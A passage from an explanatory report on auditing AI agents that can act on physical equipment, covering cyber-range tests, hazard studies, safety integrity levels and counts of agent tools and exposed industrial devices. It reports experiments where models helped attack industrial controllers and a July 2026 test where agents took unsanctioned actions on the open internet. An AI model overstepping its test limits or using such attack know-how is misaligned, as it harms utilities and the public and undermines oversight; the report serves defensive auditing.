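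Jones, in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*, reported on an experiment published around the start of September 2026. It found that Claude could help attackers develop strategies against programmable logic controllers (PLCs) that water utilities and other industries use. Fadilpašić also covered the experiment, in *AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT*, and called the situation "not disastrous just yet".

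This is evidence about a person working with a model, not an agent working alone. How much help the model needs affects who could repeat the result. If an expert has to correct it every few minutes, the model mostly saves time for people who already have the skill, but if it needs only occasional correction, many more people could do the same. The hours of human steering, the cost and the number of devices the testers damaged are therefore as important as the final outcome. The damaged devices matter because a laboratory can replace a broken controller, while an attacker may get only one chance at a real one.

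Later that autumn, Sabin, in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, reported further research pointing the same way.

### Testing for the defenders

The same methods can help the people who run a plant. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, operates a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant on behalf of CISA. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes how researchers there used Claude in summer 2025 to recreate attacks on the simulated plant. In this practice, called adversary emulation, security teams copy a known attacker's methods, check whether the defences detect or stop them, make changes, and run the same attack again.

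The laboratory estimated that Claude reduced the time to reconstruct an attack from several weeks to three hours. A plant could then repeat the test whenever someone replaced a controller or connected a new agent, where before it might have tested once and relied on the result for years. The estimate comes from the researchers who built the system and appears in an article by the company that sells the model. The researchers had already written software that let Claude act on the network, and other plants would have to do the same.

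In the project, the researchers gave Claude a set of ready-made tools, one of which sometimes failed. In one run, Claude recognised the failure and used a different known technique to achieve the same thing. A permission list based on an inventory of the agent's tools would have included the method that failed but not the one that worked. The model was Claude Sonnet 4, which was already behind Anthropic's best models when the company published the article.

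### What a range leaves out

AISI's ranges have no security staff watching the network and little of the software that normally detects intruders. The agent also isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore says it cannot tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system, and it plans to add monitoring and live responses to future ranges. Booz Allen describes the office network in its earlier test as defended, and about two-thirds of the models still reliably got into it without a login. However, Booz Allen used the intrusion sensors to verify the scores, which is different from having staff who cut off intruders.

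Sceptics have made a broader version of this objection. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* notes their argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, yet GPT-5.5's release did not lead to a catastrophe. This is a fair reason not to treat a test score as a forecast of attacks, since attacks also depend on who has the model, what they want and how well their targets defend themselves. The argument is much weaker when applied to an audit of a particular building or plant, because the absence of a disaster elsewhere is little evidence of whether an agent could change the heating there.

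The lack of defenders matters less when the agent belongs to the organisation. Security staff mostly look for intruders. An agent that uses its own login to open a page it is allowed to see would look like an employee doing ordinary work, and might not set off an alarm. A test without defenders could be fairly realistic for this case, unless the organisation also monitors for unusual set points.

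Simplified plants are a more serious problem for an audit of physical effects. If a range leaves out the safety system, a test can show that an agent sent a command to a heater but not whether the tank would have overheated. If it leaves out the operators, the test can't show whether someone would have noticed the temperature rising and switched to manual control. Both omissions make the agent look more dangerous than it is. Other omissions make it look less dangerous. For example, a real site may have a forgotten maintenance connection that a copy built from the official drawings would not include.

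Cooling Tower therefore gives very little information about how far an agent would get at any particular site. To find that out, organisations need a copy of their own systems, with the same controllers and settings, and they have to update it as the site changes. A large utility might manage this, but a company with one office probably couldn't justify it. The company could instead test the agent on a spare thermostat and a copy of the staff web page, which would cover most of what the agent can physically do there.

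### Keeping the test isolated

In July 2026, AI agents in a UK cyber test took unsanctioned actions on the open internet that affected real people outside the test, although AISI's *Incident Report* found no evidence of harm. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. It had judged this an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved.

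AISI now requires testers to justify internet access for each test and is adding finer controls over what agents can connect to. It is also introducing monitoring that can block actions during a test, because its general security monitoring had detected the July activity only after the fact. It is also checking that each task can be solved within the rules, since some of the agents had been wrongly led to believe that theirs could not, and AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards unintended solutions. A test's design should limit the damage in advance, without relying on the agent to stay within the test environment. In October, US agencies led by CISA and the National Security Agency published voluntary guidance on isolating tests of advanced models. Johnson, in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the government's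 most detailed guidance on the subject.

A simulated network is not isolated if it contains a working password or access token. If a tester copies the thermostat agent into one and forgets to replace its token, the agent's commands will go through Google's cloud service and heat a real room. Before each test involving actuators, testers should replace every credential, disconnect working equipment, and make sure a person can cut the power to any actuator that remains connected.

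Isolation makes a test less realistic, especially for an agent whose main tool is a web browser. Testers can copy the sites it normally uses, but not the rest of the web. They may have to accept that the test will miss some of what the agent could reach, since the alternative is to run it on other people's systems.

### How quickly results go out of date

AISI estimates the length of cyber task that the best models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. AISI warns that the trend is not a prediction, and it has only six tasks of eight hours or more. Still, a year-old test would have used a much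 weaker attacker than the one an organisation now faces.

The tests also become outdated. Mythos Preview completed all six of those long tasks every time, even with the small token budget, so the tasks can no longer show whether a newer model is better. Booz Allen has already reissued *The Offensive Frontier* with results for newer models that replace some of its original rankings.

A successful attempt stays informative for longer than a failed one. If an agent changed the heating through the staff web page, that finding holds for later models too, until someone closes off the page. A failure applies only to the model version, budget and supporting software used in the test. An auditor should therefore write "did not reach the heater in ten attempts" in an inventory, with the model version, token budget and date, rather than "cannot reach the heater". The test can support that claim, and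 the next auditor will be able to see when it needs repeating.

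## The view that an audit should start from the physical harm

The auditor first decides which physical outcomes must never happen, then finds out what physically prevents each one, and looks at the software afterwards. One reason to start with the equipment is that testers have to repeat a test of an agent's reach when a better model comes out, while a furnace's limit switch works the same way whichever program turned on the heat.

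### Few harms, many routes

The office agent had only four tools, and the auditor could not finish the entry for one of them. A plant may have hundreds of programs, some on suppliers' servers, and the routes between them can change with any update. The serious physical outcomes are far fewer and change slowly. A fuel tank can overflow, leak, catch fire or collapse, and all of these were possible before anyone connected it to a network.

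Starting from the harm also covers routes that nobody has found. A switch that cuts the pump's power when the tank is nearly full can stop an overfill caused by an agent, an intruder, a faulty gauge or a tired operator, and the auditor doesn't have to know which is most likely. But the auditor learns little about the agents. Even if the switch works very well, an agent could still have access to the pump that it doesn't need, which a permission list would show.

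### Hazard and operability studies

Process engineers often look for possible harms with a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. People who design, run and maintain a plant go through it one section at a time. They state what the section is meant to do, such as filling a tank to nine metres, and apply a fixed set of guide words to find ways it could go wrong. Pepperl+Fuchs, which makes industrial sensors, lists 11 guide words from the international standard for the method. For each deviation, the team records the causes, the consequences and any existing protection. Part of the record for a fuel tank might look like this:

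| Guide word | Deviation | Consequence | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| More | Level rises above the maximum | Fuel spills | High-level cut-out |
| Reverse | Fuel flows back down the supply line | Tank empties into the line | Non-return valve |
| Other than | Wrong fuel arrives | Contaminated stock | Sample before unloading |
| Before | Pump starts before the valve opens | Pressure builds up in the pipe | Relief valve |

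A HAZOP might already list a stuck valve and a mistaken operator as causes of a high level. Adding "command from an AI agent" takes one line, and the consequence stays the same, so much of the auditor's work is already done at a plant with an up-to-date HAZOP. The guide words about timing are especially useful for agents, because an agent could send two commands in the wrong order, and a list of permitted values would not reveal the problem if each command was within its range.

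A HAZOP team usually considers one deviation at a time and may dismiss two simultaneous faults as too unlikely. That is less reasonable for an agent that controls several devices than for parts that wear out independently, because one misunderstanding by the agent could affect every device. The auditor should therefore reconsider any combination the team dismissed.

### Consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering

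The US government's Idaho National Laboratory (INL) developed a method called consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering (CCE), which deals with deliberate misuse. Control Global's *Cyber-informed engineering protects proactively* describes CCE as the first practical form of a broader approach that tries to remove weaknesses early in a system's design.

Idaho National Laboratory explains that CCE starts by assuming a skilled and determined attacker will get into the network. *CCE Phase 1* (Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel, 2020) tells teams to assume that the attacker also has every password, understands the equipment and has plenty of resources. This greatly overstates the access of an agent that books meeting rooms, but it means the auditor does not have to predict which model could find which route.

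The method has four phases. In the first, consequence prioritisation, the team decides which events would be catastrophic for the organisation. It sets a threshold, such as an outage that costs more than a million dollars to repair. It then lists events that would cross the threshold and removes any that nobody could cause through software. It scores the rest on criteria such as duration, safety, cost and how much the organisation could trust the system after a repair. The scoring gives little weight to the likelihood of an attack.

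In the second phase, the team maps the systems and processes on which each high-consequence event depends, to find "unverified trust", meaning anything the organisation relies on without having checked it, such as a supplier's assurance that a cut-out is separate from the control network. In the third phase, the team works out what an attacker would need in order to cause the event, so that the organisation knows what to protect. The results are sensitive, and the organisation should keep them out of any folder its agents can read.

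The fourth phase deals with prevention. Freeman and colleagues distinguish protections, which make the event impossible to cause through software, from mitigations, which help people detect it, respond to it or recover from it. In their example of a protection, a PLC controls a tank's pump, and a separate float switch physically disconnects the pump from its power supply when the liquid gets too high. A mitigation for the same tank might be an alarm for unusual pump commands, which would be useful but would still require someone to stop the pump in time.

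### Safety integrity levels

A float switch can stick, so the auditor also needs to know how often a protection fails. Engineers express this as a safety integrity level (SIL). For equipment that has to act no more than about once a year, the level corresponds to the average probability that it fails when needed. PR electronics, a maker of industrial signal equipment, publishes the probability ranges for each level from IEC 61511, the process industry's standard.

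Suppose that a tank has a high-level cut-out, and that once a year a command arrives that would overfill the tank if nothing intervened. The command might come from an agent that has misread a delivery schedule. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* gives the relation between the three quantities, which for the tank is:

overfills per year = unsafe commands per year × probability that the cut-out fails

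| Level | Probability of failure when needed | Expected overfills at one unsafe command a year |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | One every 10 to 100 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | One every 100 to 1,000 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | One every 1,000 to 10,000 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | One every 10,000 to 100,000 years |

These are long-run averages, and they can make a system sound safer than it is. If a tank receives one unsafe command a year and its cut-out fails once in 100 demands, it would overfill once a century on average, but the chance of at least one overfill in 30 years is about 26%. A site with 20 such tanks would have an overfill every five years on average. The higher levels are also uncommon. According to *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites*, by the board that investigated the 2005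 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, most safety systems in the UK's chemical and petrochemical industries are SIL 1 or SIL 2, partly because engineers prefer not to rely on these systems alone.

The board also quotes a US operator's figure of one overfill in every 3,300 filling operations. At that rate, a site that filled one tank a day would have an overfill about every nine years, even without AI agents. An auditor could use a figure like this to judge whether an agent makes overfills more frequent.

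People are less reliable than the better cut-outs. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, puts the probability that an operator fails to take the correct action when needed at typically 1 in 10, and at best 1 in 100 with exceptional care in training and alarm design. Those figures are for operators in well-designed systems. Approving an agent's commands is a different task, and an auditor has no good reason to assume that people would do it more reliably, particularly after dozens of requests in one day.

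The number of unsafe commands matters as much as the quality of the cut-out. Designers may have assumed that operators would make a serious mistake once in several years, but an agent that adjusts the pump every few minutes has far more chances to make one. When a cut-out is needed more than once a year, engineers rate it by dangerous failures per hour, and the simple multiplication no longer applies. The auditor should ask what rate of unsafe commands the designers assumed and compare it with the rate in the agent's logs.

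A cut-out can also break without anyone noticing, because it does nothing on an ordinary day. Suppose it fails this way once in 50 years on average, and a technician tests it every year. A fault would then go unnoticed for about six months on average, so the chance that the cut-out is broken at any given moment is roughly 1 in 100. If the technician tests it only every five years, the chance rises to about 1 in 20. This change in the maintenance schedule would drop the same cut-out from the border of SIL 2 to well inside SIL 1. An inventory should therefore give the date of the last test beside the SIL.

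### When the cut-out shares a network with the controller

The multiplication is valid only if the unsafe command and the failure of the cut-out are unrelated. If the cut-out is on the same network as the pump's controller, one cause can produce both the command and the failure. An intruder could change the settings of both devices, as could an agent with access to them, and a faulty update could stop both devices from working.

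Suppose the cut-out fails by chance once in 1,000 demands, but one unsafe command in ten comes with a change that also disables the cut-out. The expected number of overfills per year is then 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.001), or about 0.101. That is about one every ten years, compared with one every thousand years in the original calculation. Buying a better cut-out would hardly help, since nearly all of the risk comes from the shared cause. If the same cause always disabled the cut-out, the tank would overflow every year.

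The one-in-ten figure is only an illustration, and nobody could look up the true figure for a particular plant. A component's failure rate comes from experience with many similar components, but no comparable record exists of how often an agent or an intruder would change two settings at once. The practical answer is to remove the connection. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009) recommends overfill protection of at least SIL 1, preferably automatic, and physically and electrically separate from the system that measures the tank's level. HSE also advises using different technologies for the two systems, because identical devices can share a fault even when no cable connects them.

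Some connections are easy to miss. A cut-out may have its own sensor but share a power supply with the controller, or send its status to the operator's screen over a link that also accepts commands. In the 2017 Triton incident, intruders got into a plant's safety system. CISA and its partners list bypassed safety processes among the risks of using AI in operational technology. The auditor should also check who can reset a cut-out after it has acted. If an agent can reset it remotely and restart the pump, the cut-out may only delay the overfill.

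### Protections that need no software

Some protections have no settings that a program could change. A relief valve stays shut until the pressure inside a vessel overcomes the valve's spring. A mechanical stop is a solid part that keeps a valve from opening too far or a robot arm from swinging into a walkway. A bund, the wall around a storage tank, holds spilled liquid whatever caused the spill. HSE recommends measures like relief valves and bunds alongside electronic safety systems, and prefers simple technology to complex.

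The size of the equipment can also protect against harm. If a supply vessel holds less than the empty space in a tank, one delivery cannot overfill the tank. A small heater may be unable to make a large room dangerously hot. An engineer can check these limits with a few measurements, and they remain valid until someone changes the equipment.

Physical safeguards still need inspection. Relief valves corrode, and a technician can fit the wrong spring. At Coryton in England in 2006, oil from an overfilled tank escaped through a faulty drain valve in the bund, though it did no harm. Each safeguard also protects against only one kind of harm. A relief valve may keep a vessel from bursting by releasing its contents, but the release is dangerous if the contents are toxic. A mechanical stop on a valve doesn't prevent a command from closing it at the wrong time.

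Shutting a valve by hand is another protection that doesn't depend on software, if someone can get there in time. Under the fuel storage standards, the gap between the final warning level and the overflow level must be large enough to give someone time to notice the problem, decide what to do, walk to the valve and close it. If the level rises by 60 cm an hour and the response takes 20 minutes, the gap must be at least 20 cm. An agent that can increase the pumping rate could make a safe gap too small, so the auditor should calculate the gap using the fastest rate the pump can physically deliver.

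The investigation board also wanted the site receiving fuel to be able to stop a transfer without off-site help or a working communications link. The same requirement would suit cloud-connected equipment, because a machine that can only be stopped through the manufacturer's website can't be stopped when the connection fails.

### Running a plant by hand

Stopping a pump by hand is much easier than running a whole plant that way for days. In 2026, the SANS Institute asked 696 industrial security practitioners whether their critical operations could continue safely in manual mode for more than 48 hours. Only 15% said they were fully capable, 34% said they were partially capable, and 40% did not know, as Zorz (2026) reports in *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*.

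SANS asked security executives a different question, about what would happen if attackers fully compromised the organisation's office computing. All who answered expected production to continue, 38% indefinitely on isolated control systems and 62% for a time on manual controls. The two sets of answers can both be right, since "for a time" could mean a single day. *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* (Hinton, 2026) gives other reasons for caution. SANS did not disclose how many executives took part. Seven security vendors sponsored the survey, and several of them sell tools for monitoring industrial networks.

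The large share of "don't know" answers may matter more than the 15%. An organisation can find out by practising, but only 29% of respondents tested their resilience plans at least once a year, and 16% had never formally tested them. The executives reported that plant managers and frontline operators, the people who would turn the valves, had to attend exercises in only 58% of programmes, compared with 83% for office IT security. Among practitioners, 68% said that losing one or two key people would delay their response or put it at severe risk.

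The survey question was about continuing production, so plants outside the 15% may still be able to shut down safely. Shutting down may be an acceptable response to a misbehaving agent at a paint factory, but an interruption in supply may be the harm a water utility wants to prevent. CISA advises that plants should be able to return to manual control if the AI fails, but few plants are sure they can operate that way for long. An auditor should ask when staff last ran the process by hand and for how many hours, and record the answer with the equipment's entry in the audit.

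### Where this approach works less well

Starting from the harm requires somebody who understands the plant. Freeman and colleagues call CCE "a considerable undertaking", and it needs engineers as well as security specialists. Idaho National Laboratory (INL) runs its top tier of engagements with organisations it considers highly critical to national security, according to the laboratory's *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering* (2021). A small water company could use the basic questions, but might struggle to find the people to answer them.

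A site may be unable to make the changes an audit calls for. Strand, who owns a security company, raises this objection in The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security* (2026). He agrees with the usual recommendations but points out that many old systems are hard to replace and that isolating some of them would cause serious operational problems. The fuel storage standards let a site use other measures if separate automatic protection would create a more serious risk elsewhere, but the site has to demonstrate that those measures reduce the risk equally well. Simple devices often avoid the problem, since a site can add a float switch to an old pump without replacing the control system.

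A threshold for serious harm also excludes much of what an ordinary agent might do. An office agent that unlocks a store room or leaves the heating off all weekend would cause far less than a million dollars of damage. The office could set a much lower threshold, but its list of harms would then be nearly as long as the list of tools.

The method is even harder to apply in homes. A thermostat's manufacturer does not know whether the device will heat an empty garage or a sick person's bedroom, and few households have an engineer to work out what their equipment could do. Many protections in homes and offices also have no SIL. Even at industrial sites, HSE's inspectors find safety functions whose reliability nobody has determined. In *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low / undefined safety integrity*, HSE tells inspectors to expect regular testing of these functions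 and, where practicable, separation from the controls. An auditor who finds such a device should write "unknown" rather than use a number from the table.

The approach works even less well for people whom an agent hires. An engineer can list what a pump could do because the pump is bolted to the floor and connected to particular pipes. A hired person can go almost anywhere and use whatever equipment is there, so there is no fixed process to study.

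A study of one site can also miss harm that arises only when many small devices act together. CCE partly allows for this, because its scoring includes how widely an organisation has deployed a technology. But the devices may belong to thousands of households and businesses. None of these would cross any sensible threshold alone, and no owner would have a reason to add up the effects of everyone's devices.

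## The view that whole markets of tools and devices should be measured

A household that lets an agent control its heating can't tell how many others have done the same, and neither can the local electricity network operator. Some researchers therefore measure whole markets, counting the tools that developers publish for agents, the actions that agents take, and the industrial devices reachable from the public internet.

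### Reasons to measure a whole market

Many agents run on the same few AI models. If an update made one of these models misread temperatures, thousands of buildings could be too cold on the same morning, and each owner would see only a local fault. Merlin Stein, of AISI and the University of Oxford, warns of such correlated failures in *How are AI agents used?*, published in March 2026. Some regulators already track how heavily critical organisations depend on a few models, and Stein suggests also tracking the tools those organisations' agents use.

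Published tools can also give early warning of wider use. In December 2024, a developer put an unofficial Google Calendar server on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Anthropic added a calendar tool to its assistant four months later, and OpenAI did so four months after that. A tool for cryptocurrency wallets appeared on GitHub about three months before the official version. Stein chose these two examples, and many published tools presumably never reach a wider public, so the examples don't establish how reliable the warning is. But the information is public and a program can collect it, so it takes little effort to monitor.

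AISI has already tried this with the UK's financial authorities, who wanted to know whether agents were starting to make payments. Stein counted 47 MCP servers with payment tools in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026. A safety regulator could request the same count for tools that open valves or unlock doors, though it would be harder to produce because these tools are harder to recognise. A payment tool usually takes an amount and a recipient, while a valve tool might take only a device name and a number, as might a tool that changes the brightness of a screen.

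### How Stein counted the tools

Stein searched GitHub for projects that described themselves as MCP servers and had at least one star, a kind of public bookmark. He added servers from Smithery, a registry of agent tools, and checked two popular lists for any he had missed. The search began with 73,338 possible servers. He removed duplicates, then used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, to discard entries that were only documentation or unrelated code. That left 19,388 servers with clearly described tools, for a total of 177,436 tools, or about nine per server.

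The same model then used the NIST taxonomy to label each tool as perception, reasoning or action and to give it a finer type, such as "physical extensions". It classified each server by whether it gave access to a limited environment, such as one company's API, or an open one, such as the web. It also matched each tool to a kind of work from a US government database of 18,796 occupational tasks.

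To check the labels, 14 people with master's degrees or doctorates in machine learning each classified 100 tools or servers without seeing the model's answers. The last column below shows how closely the raters agreed with one another, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

| Judgement | Raters' agreement with the model | Agreement among raters |
|---|---|---|
| Perception, reasoning or action | 81% | 0.7 |
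| Finer type, when the first label matched | 85% | 0.5 |
| Kind of work, by server | 78% | 0.32 |
| Limited or open environment | 72% | 0.3 |

The labels are good enough to show large shifts in the market, such as a move from reading data to taking action, but they are much less reliable for picking out physical tools. A rater and the model gave a tool the same finer type about 69% of the time, because they had to agree twice (0.81 × 0.85). Such errors affect rare categories most. If 1,000 of the 177,000 tools operate equipment and the model wrongly adds 1% of the others, the resulting list would contain about 1,760 false entries, which would outnumber the genuine ones.

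The model also labelled the tools from their names, descriptions and other documentation, without running them. If a description left out a side effect, as Shi and colleagues found in some MCP servers, the label would probably omit it too.

### More tools, and more that act

The number of public tools grew 36-fold in 13 months, from about 4,888 in January 2025 to 177,000 in February 2026. The growth rate is approximate because Stein dated each tool by when its server first appeared. A server from January 2025 is counted with the tools it had that October, which inflates the early total. That total also leaves out servers that developers deleted before he collected the data, which lowers it. Neither error is likely to change the finding that growth was very fast.

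Stein estimated use from downloads, which rose from about 80,000 to 14 million a month. Action tools made up 27% of downloads in November 2024 and 65% in February 2026. Among servers from registered companies, their share rose from 21% to 71%. Tools for controlling a browser or a whole computer caused most of the shift.

General-purpose servers grew from 41% to 50% of downloads, and 94% of those downloads involved tools that can act. But only about 14% of the tools in the dataset are general-purpose. A regulator who counted only published tools would conclude that most agents work through narrow, predictable connections, when about half of the downloads are for tools that can do almost anything a person could do at a computer.

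Downloads are a weak measure of use. Stein could match only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers to download figures, and he had to assume that each download meant one use of every tool on the server. A factory could install a server for its robot arm once and use it every day for a year, which would count as one download, while a programmer who sets up a fresh virtual computer each morning might download the same browser server 200 times that year. Copies stored inside a company and services that run on someone else's computer may not be counted at all.

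Downloads are also concentrated in a few servers. On the NPM software registry, for example, 13 servers account for 79% of downloads. The rise in action tools therefore mostly reflects the growing popularity of a handful of servers, and a single wrong label among them could shift the percentages noticeably. Stein compared the downloads with Smithery's usage records and found a bias towards programmers. IT tools made up 90% of downloads but about 80% of uses on Smithery. He recommends reading the figures as trends in what developers are trying out.

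### How few of the tools are industrial

Two-thirds of the published tools are for software development and other IT work. Only 664 tools (about 0.4% of the total), on 59 servers, are for running industrial or agricultural processes, and another 199, on 19 servers, are for managing energy. Both groups account for less than 1% of downloads. But Stein mentions a drone navigation server among the tools for high-stakes work, alongside servers for managing medication and filing taxes, so developers have begun to publish tools with serious physical effects.

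These categories are only a rough guide to physical reach, because they describe the job a tool helps with. A farming tool may only read soil moisture, while a server that controls a thermostat or a door lock might appear under IT, since setting up connected devices is IT work. The 863 industrial and energy tools are still a sensible place to start. At two minutes each, a person could check them all in about 29 hours and record which ones can operate equipment.

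Stein's ratings of stakes have a similar limitation. They come from a survey that asked US workers how their decisions affect other people and their employer's reputation or finances. The ratings apply to whole occupations and do not single out injury or damage to equipment. A tool that helps a financial manager format a spreadsheet could therefore get a higher rating than one that starts a conveyor belt. Stein found that tools for high-stakes occupations usually help with the less serious parts of the job. Medical tools, for example, process images but do not authorise prescriptions.

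### What agents did in a million tool calls

A company that runs a model can see what agents ask their tools to do, which a registry cannot show. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that Claude made for customers of the company's public API. Claude examined each call in context, scored its risk and autonomy from 1 to 10, and grouped similar calls into clusters.

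Most of the calls looked fairly safe. Nearly half were for software engineering. In 80%, the agent appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73%. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 calls in the sample.

One of the riskier clusters consisted of calls about moving containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in laboratories. Its average risk score was 4.8, compared with 6.0 for the riskiest cluster the researchers list. Its autonomy score was only 2.9, which suggests that the agents were mostly following explicit instructions. Anthropic could not tell whether the agents actually moved any chemicals, because it sees the request and its context but not the laboratory. It suspects that many of its highest-risk clusters were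 tests.

*From Prompts to Protocols* (2026) describes a laboratory system whose server gives an agent more than 40 tools, including some for laboratory devices. The agent can read data freely but needs the user's approval to change anything. Its developers demonstrated the system on simulated experiments, such as mixing colours in a virtual laboratory. If a customer used the same tools first with a simulator and then with real equipment, the requests could look identical to the company supplying the model. An auditor at the laboratory could see whether real equipment was in use.

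The 73% figure for human involvement is probably too high. When the researchers checked Claude's labels by hand, it was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. Involvement also fell as tasks became harder, from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones. The figure averages all calls, half of them in software, so it is a poor guide to how closely people supervise an agent that handles chemicals.

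Reversibility is difficult to judge from a single API call, and the researchers could not link separate calls into a continuous session. An agent that opens a valve can close it again, so a model might reasonably label that call reversible. If the agent then makes no further call for an hour, the tank may overflow, but the first call would still get the same label.

The clusters also omit rare uses, because Anthropic's system protects customers' privacy by leaving out any cluster with too few calls or customers. If three factories were using Claude to run pumps, their calls would count towards the overall percentages, but the pumps wouldn't appear in the list of clusters. The sample doesn't include agents built on other companies' models.

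### Counting industrial devices on the internet

Another way to measure the market is to scan the internet for industrial devices that respond at a public address. Any program might be able to contact these devices, whether or not someone has written an agent tool for them. *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks* (Rodda and Mavroudis, 2025) and *All that Glitters is not Gold* (Mladenov, Erdődi and Smaragdakis, 2025) give recent totals. So do three security companies, Censys (2026), Bitsight (Umbelino, *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure*, 2026) and Palo Alto Networks (*The Cartography of Risk*, 2026).

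| Source | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Rodda and Mavroudis | Devices using 15 industrial protocols | 68,243 |
| Censys | Hosts running industrial services, early 2026 | About 134,000 |
| Mladenov and colleagues | Systems using 17 industrial protocols, including decoys | About 150,000 |
| Umbelino | Addresses per month using 13 industrial protocols, 2025 | About 170,000 |
| Palo Alto Networks | "Operational technology-related devices", 2024 | Nearly 20 million |

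The largest total is nearly 300 times the smallest, mainly because the researchers counted different things. According to Help Net Security's *Industrial networks continue to leak onto the internet*, the 20 million are "devices and services" at 1.77 million addresses, or about 11 per address. One controller that offers a web page and two industrial connections could be counted several times. The research also covers remote access portals and building systems. The 20 million figure is therefore not a count of exposed machines, even though Palo Alto Networks calls them all devices.

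Honeypots, which are fake industrial systems that security researchers set up to observe attackers, also inflate the totals. Mladenov and colleagues estimated that 15% to 25% of the systems they found were honeypots, though they were less confident about a third of these. SecurityWeek's *Up to 25% of Internet-Exposed ICS Are Honeypots* adds that the share rose from 15% in April 2024 to 25% in January 2025. If the total had stayed at 150,000, the number of real systems would have fallen from 127,500 to 112,500.

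Counting hosts that are not real industrial devices can distort a trend, as a correction by Censys shows. *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%* (Underhill, 2026) reported the company's initial count in July 2026, which was about 138,000 exposed hosts, up 7% from 129,000 in 2024. In August, Censys decided that some of the hosts were probably not real industrial devices and lowered the total to 134,000. The correction removed only 3% of the hosts but almost halved the growth, to about 4%.

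Other counts differ on the direction of the trend. Bitsight's *The Unforgivable Exposure of ICS/OT* reported a 12% rise during 2024, to more than 180,000 addresses a month, and projected that the total would approach 200,000 in 2025. Umbelino reports that the total peaked in January 2025 and then stayed at around 170,000. SecurityWeek reported that another scanning service found just over 100,000 exposed systems, down slightly over the past few years. On this evidence, exposure has probably been fairly flat since 2024.

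Older figures are harder to compare, even from the same company. SecurityWeek described Bitsight's count as gradually falling from about 140,000 in 2019. But a 12% rise to 180,000 implies a starting point of about 160,000, which is higher than the 2019 figure. Bitsight must have changed what it counted or how it searched. An auditor who wants a trend should use one series with one definition.

Many industrial devices also change address often. A pump controller on a mobile connection might have three addresses in a month and appear as three devices. The error would be larger over a year, so Umbelino prefers monthly counts. He points out that nobody knows how many industrial devices exist in most countries, so a total cannot show what share is exposed. Instead, he divides each country's count by its industrial energy use. Portugal has fewer exposed addresses (1,100) than the UK (2,600), but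 more per unit of industrial energy use.

Finding a device does not always reveal who can disconnect it. Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) reports that about 70% of the exposed hosts are on consumer and mobile networks. The public record for such an address often names the telephone company, which has no control over the pump or well connected there. Scans are still useful to owners, because suppliers sometimes install mobile modems that are missing from a site's own records. An organisation could compare its asset inventory with a scan of its known addresses, but a modem on a telephone company's address might appear in neither.

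These totals do not measure how many actuators agents can operate. Some exposed devices only report measurements, and others require a login. The scans would also normally miss a thermostat that receives its commands through the manufacturer's cloud service, although an agent with the right token can use it to raise the temperature.

### Tools that no registry contains

Companies often write tools for their own use and never publish them, so Stein calls his results a lower bound. The undercount is probably larger for physical equipment than for calendars, since a plant has little reason to share a tool built for its own pumps. A search of public code could easily miss the tools of the Microsoft data-centre agents that Malik and colleagues described, as well as the requests that agents post on marketplaces for human labour.

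Surveys and interviews can cover private tools, but Stein estimates that they detect new uses months or a year later than monitoring public code does. He suggests monitoring published tools first, to find out what deserves attention, and then asking companies and model providers about it. For actuators, a regulator might notice a cluster of new irrigation tools and then ask water companies whether they have built anything similar.

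Public servers can also disappear before anyone examines them. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) cites a count of more than 21,000 MCP servers reachable on the internet in May 2026. Padilla's own searches that July confirmed 640 servers, using 11 sources because no single one covered the market adequately. Of the 464 he confirmed in one round, 41.6% were gone three days later. Some may have moved to a new address or been switched off only briefly, but a yearly survey would miss most such short-lived servers.

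General-purpose tools are as hard to interpret in a market count as the browser was in the office agent's permission list, because a tool called "run command" has the same name whether it renames a file or moves a robot arm. *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* (2026) compares MCP tools with direct access to a computer's command line. An MCP server exposes only the operations it declares, while the command line gives an agent everything the computer allows by default. An agent with a command line may not need a published tool for a device if it can write the request itself.

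Stein proposes counting "skills" instead, which are written instructions for doing a particular job with the tools an agent has. Developers publish many of them online. A skill for adjusting greenhouse vents would show a physical use that "run command" hides, but counting skills would miss anything an agent works out without instructions.

Agents are also helping to write the tools. Stein found signs of AI assistance, such as a coding agent's name in the project's history, in 6% of new servers in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026. The true share may be higher. In a sample of 197 projects, a commercial detector flagged much of the documentation as AI-written for 85, only 24 of which Stein's method had flagged. The two methods measure different things, though, since a person can write the code and have a chatbot write the documentation.

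So far these are mostly tools that people decided to publish, with an agent's help, so the count still includes them. Stein expects his method to stop being useful if agents start building their own tools as needed. An agent could write a short program to control a heater, run it once and delete it, and no registry would list it. The heater's manufacturer might still have a record if the command went through its cloud service.

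## Does software access lead to physical damage? The record of industrial incidents

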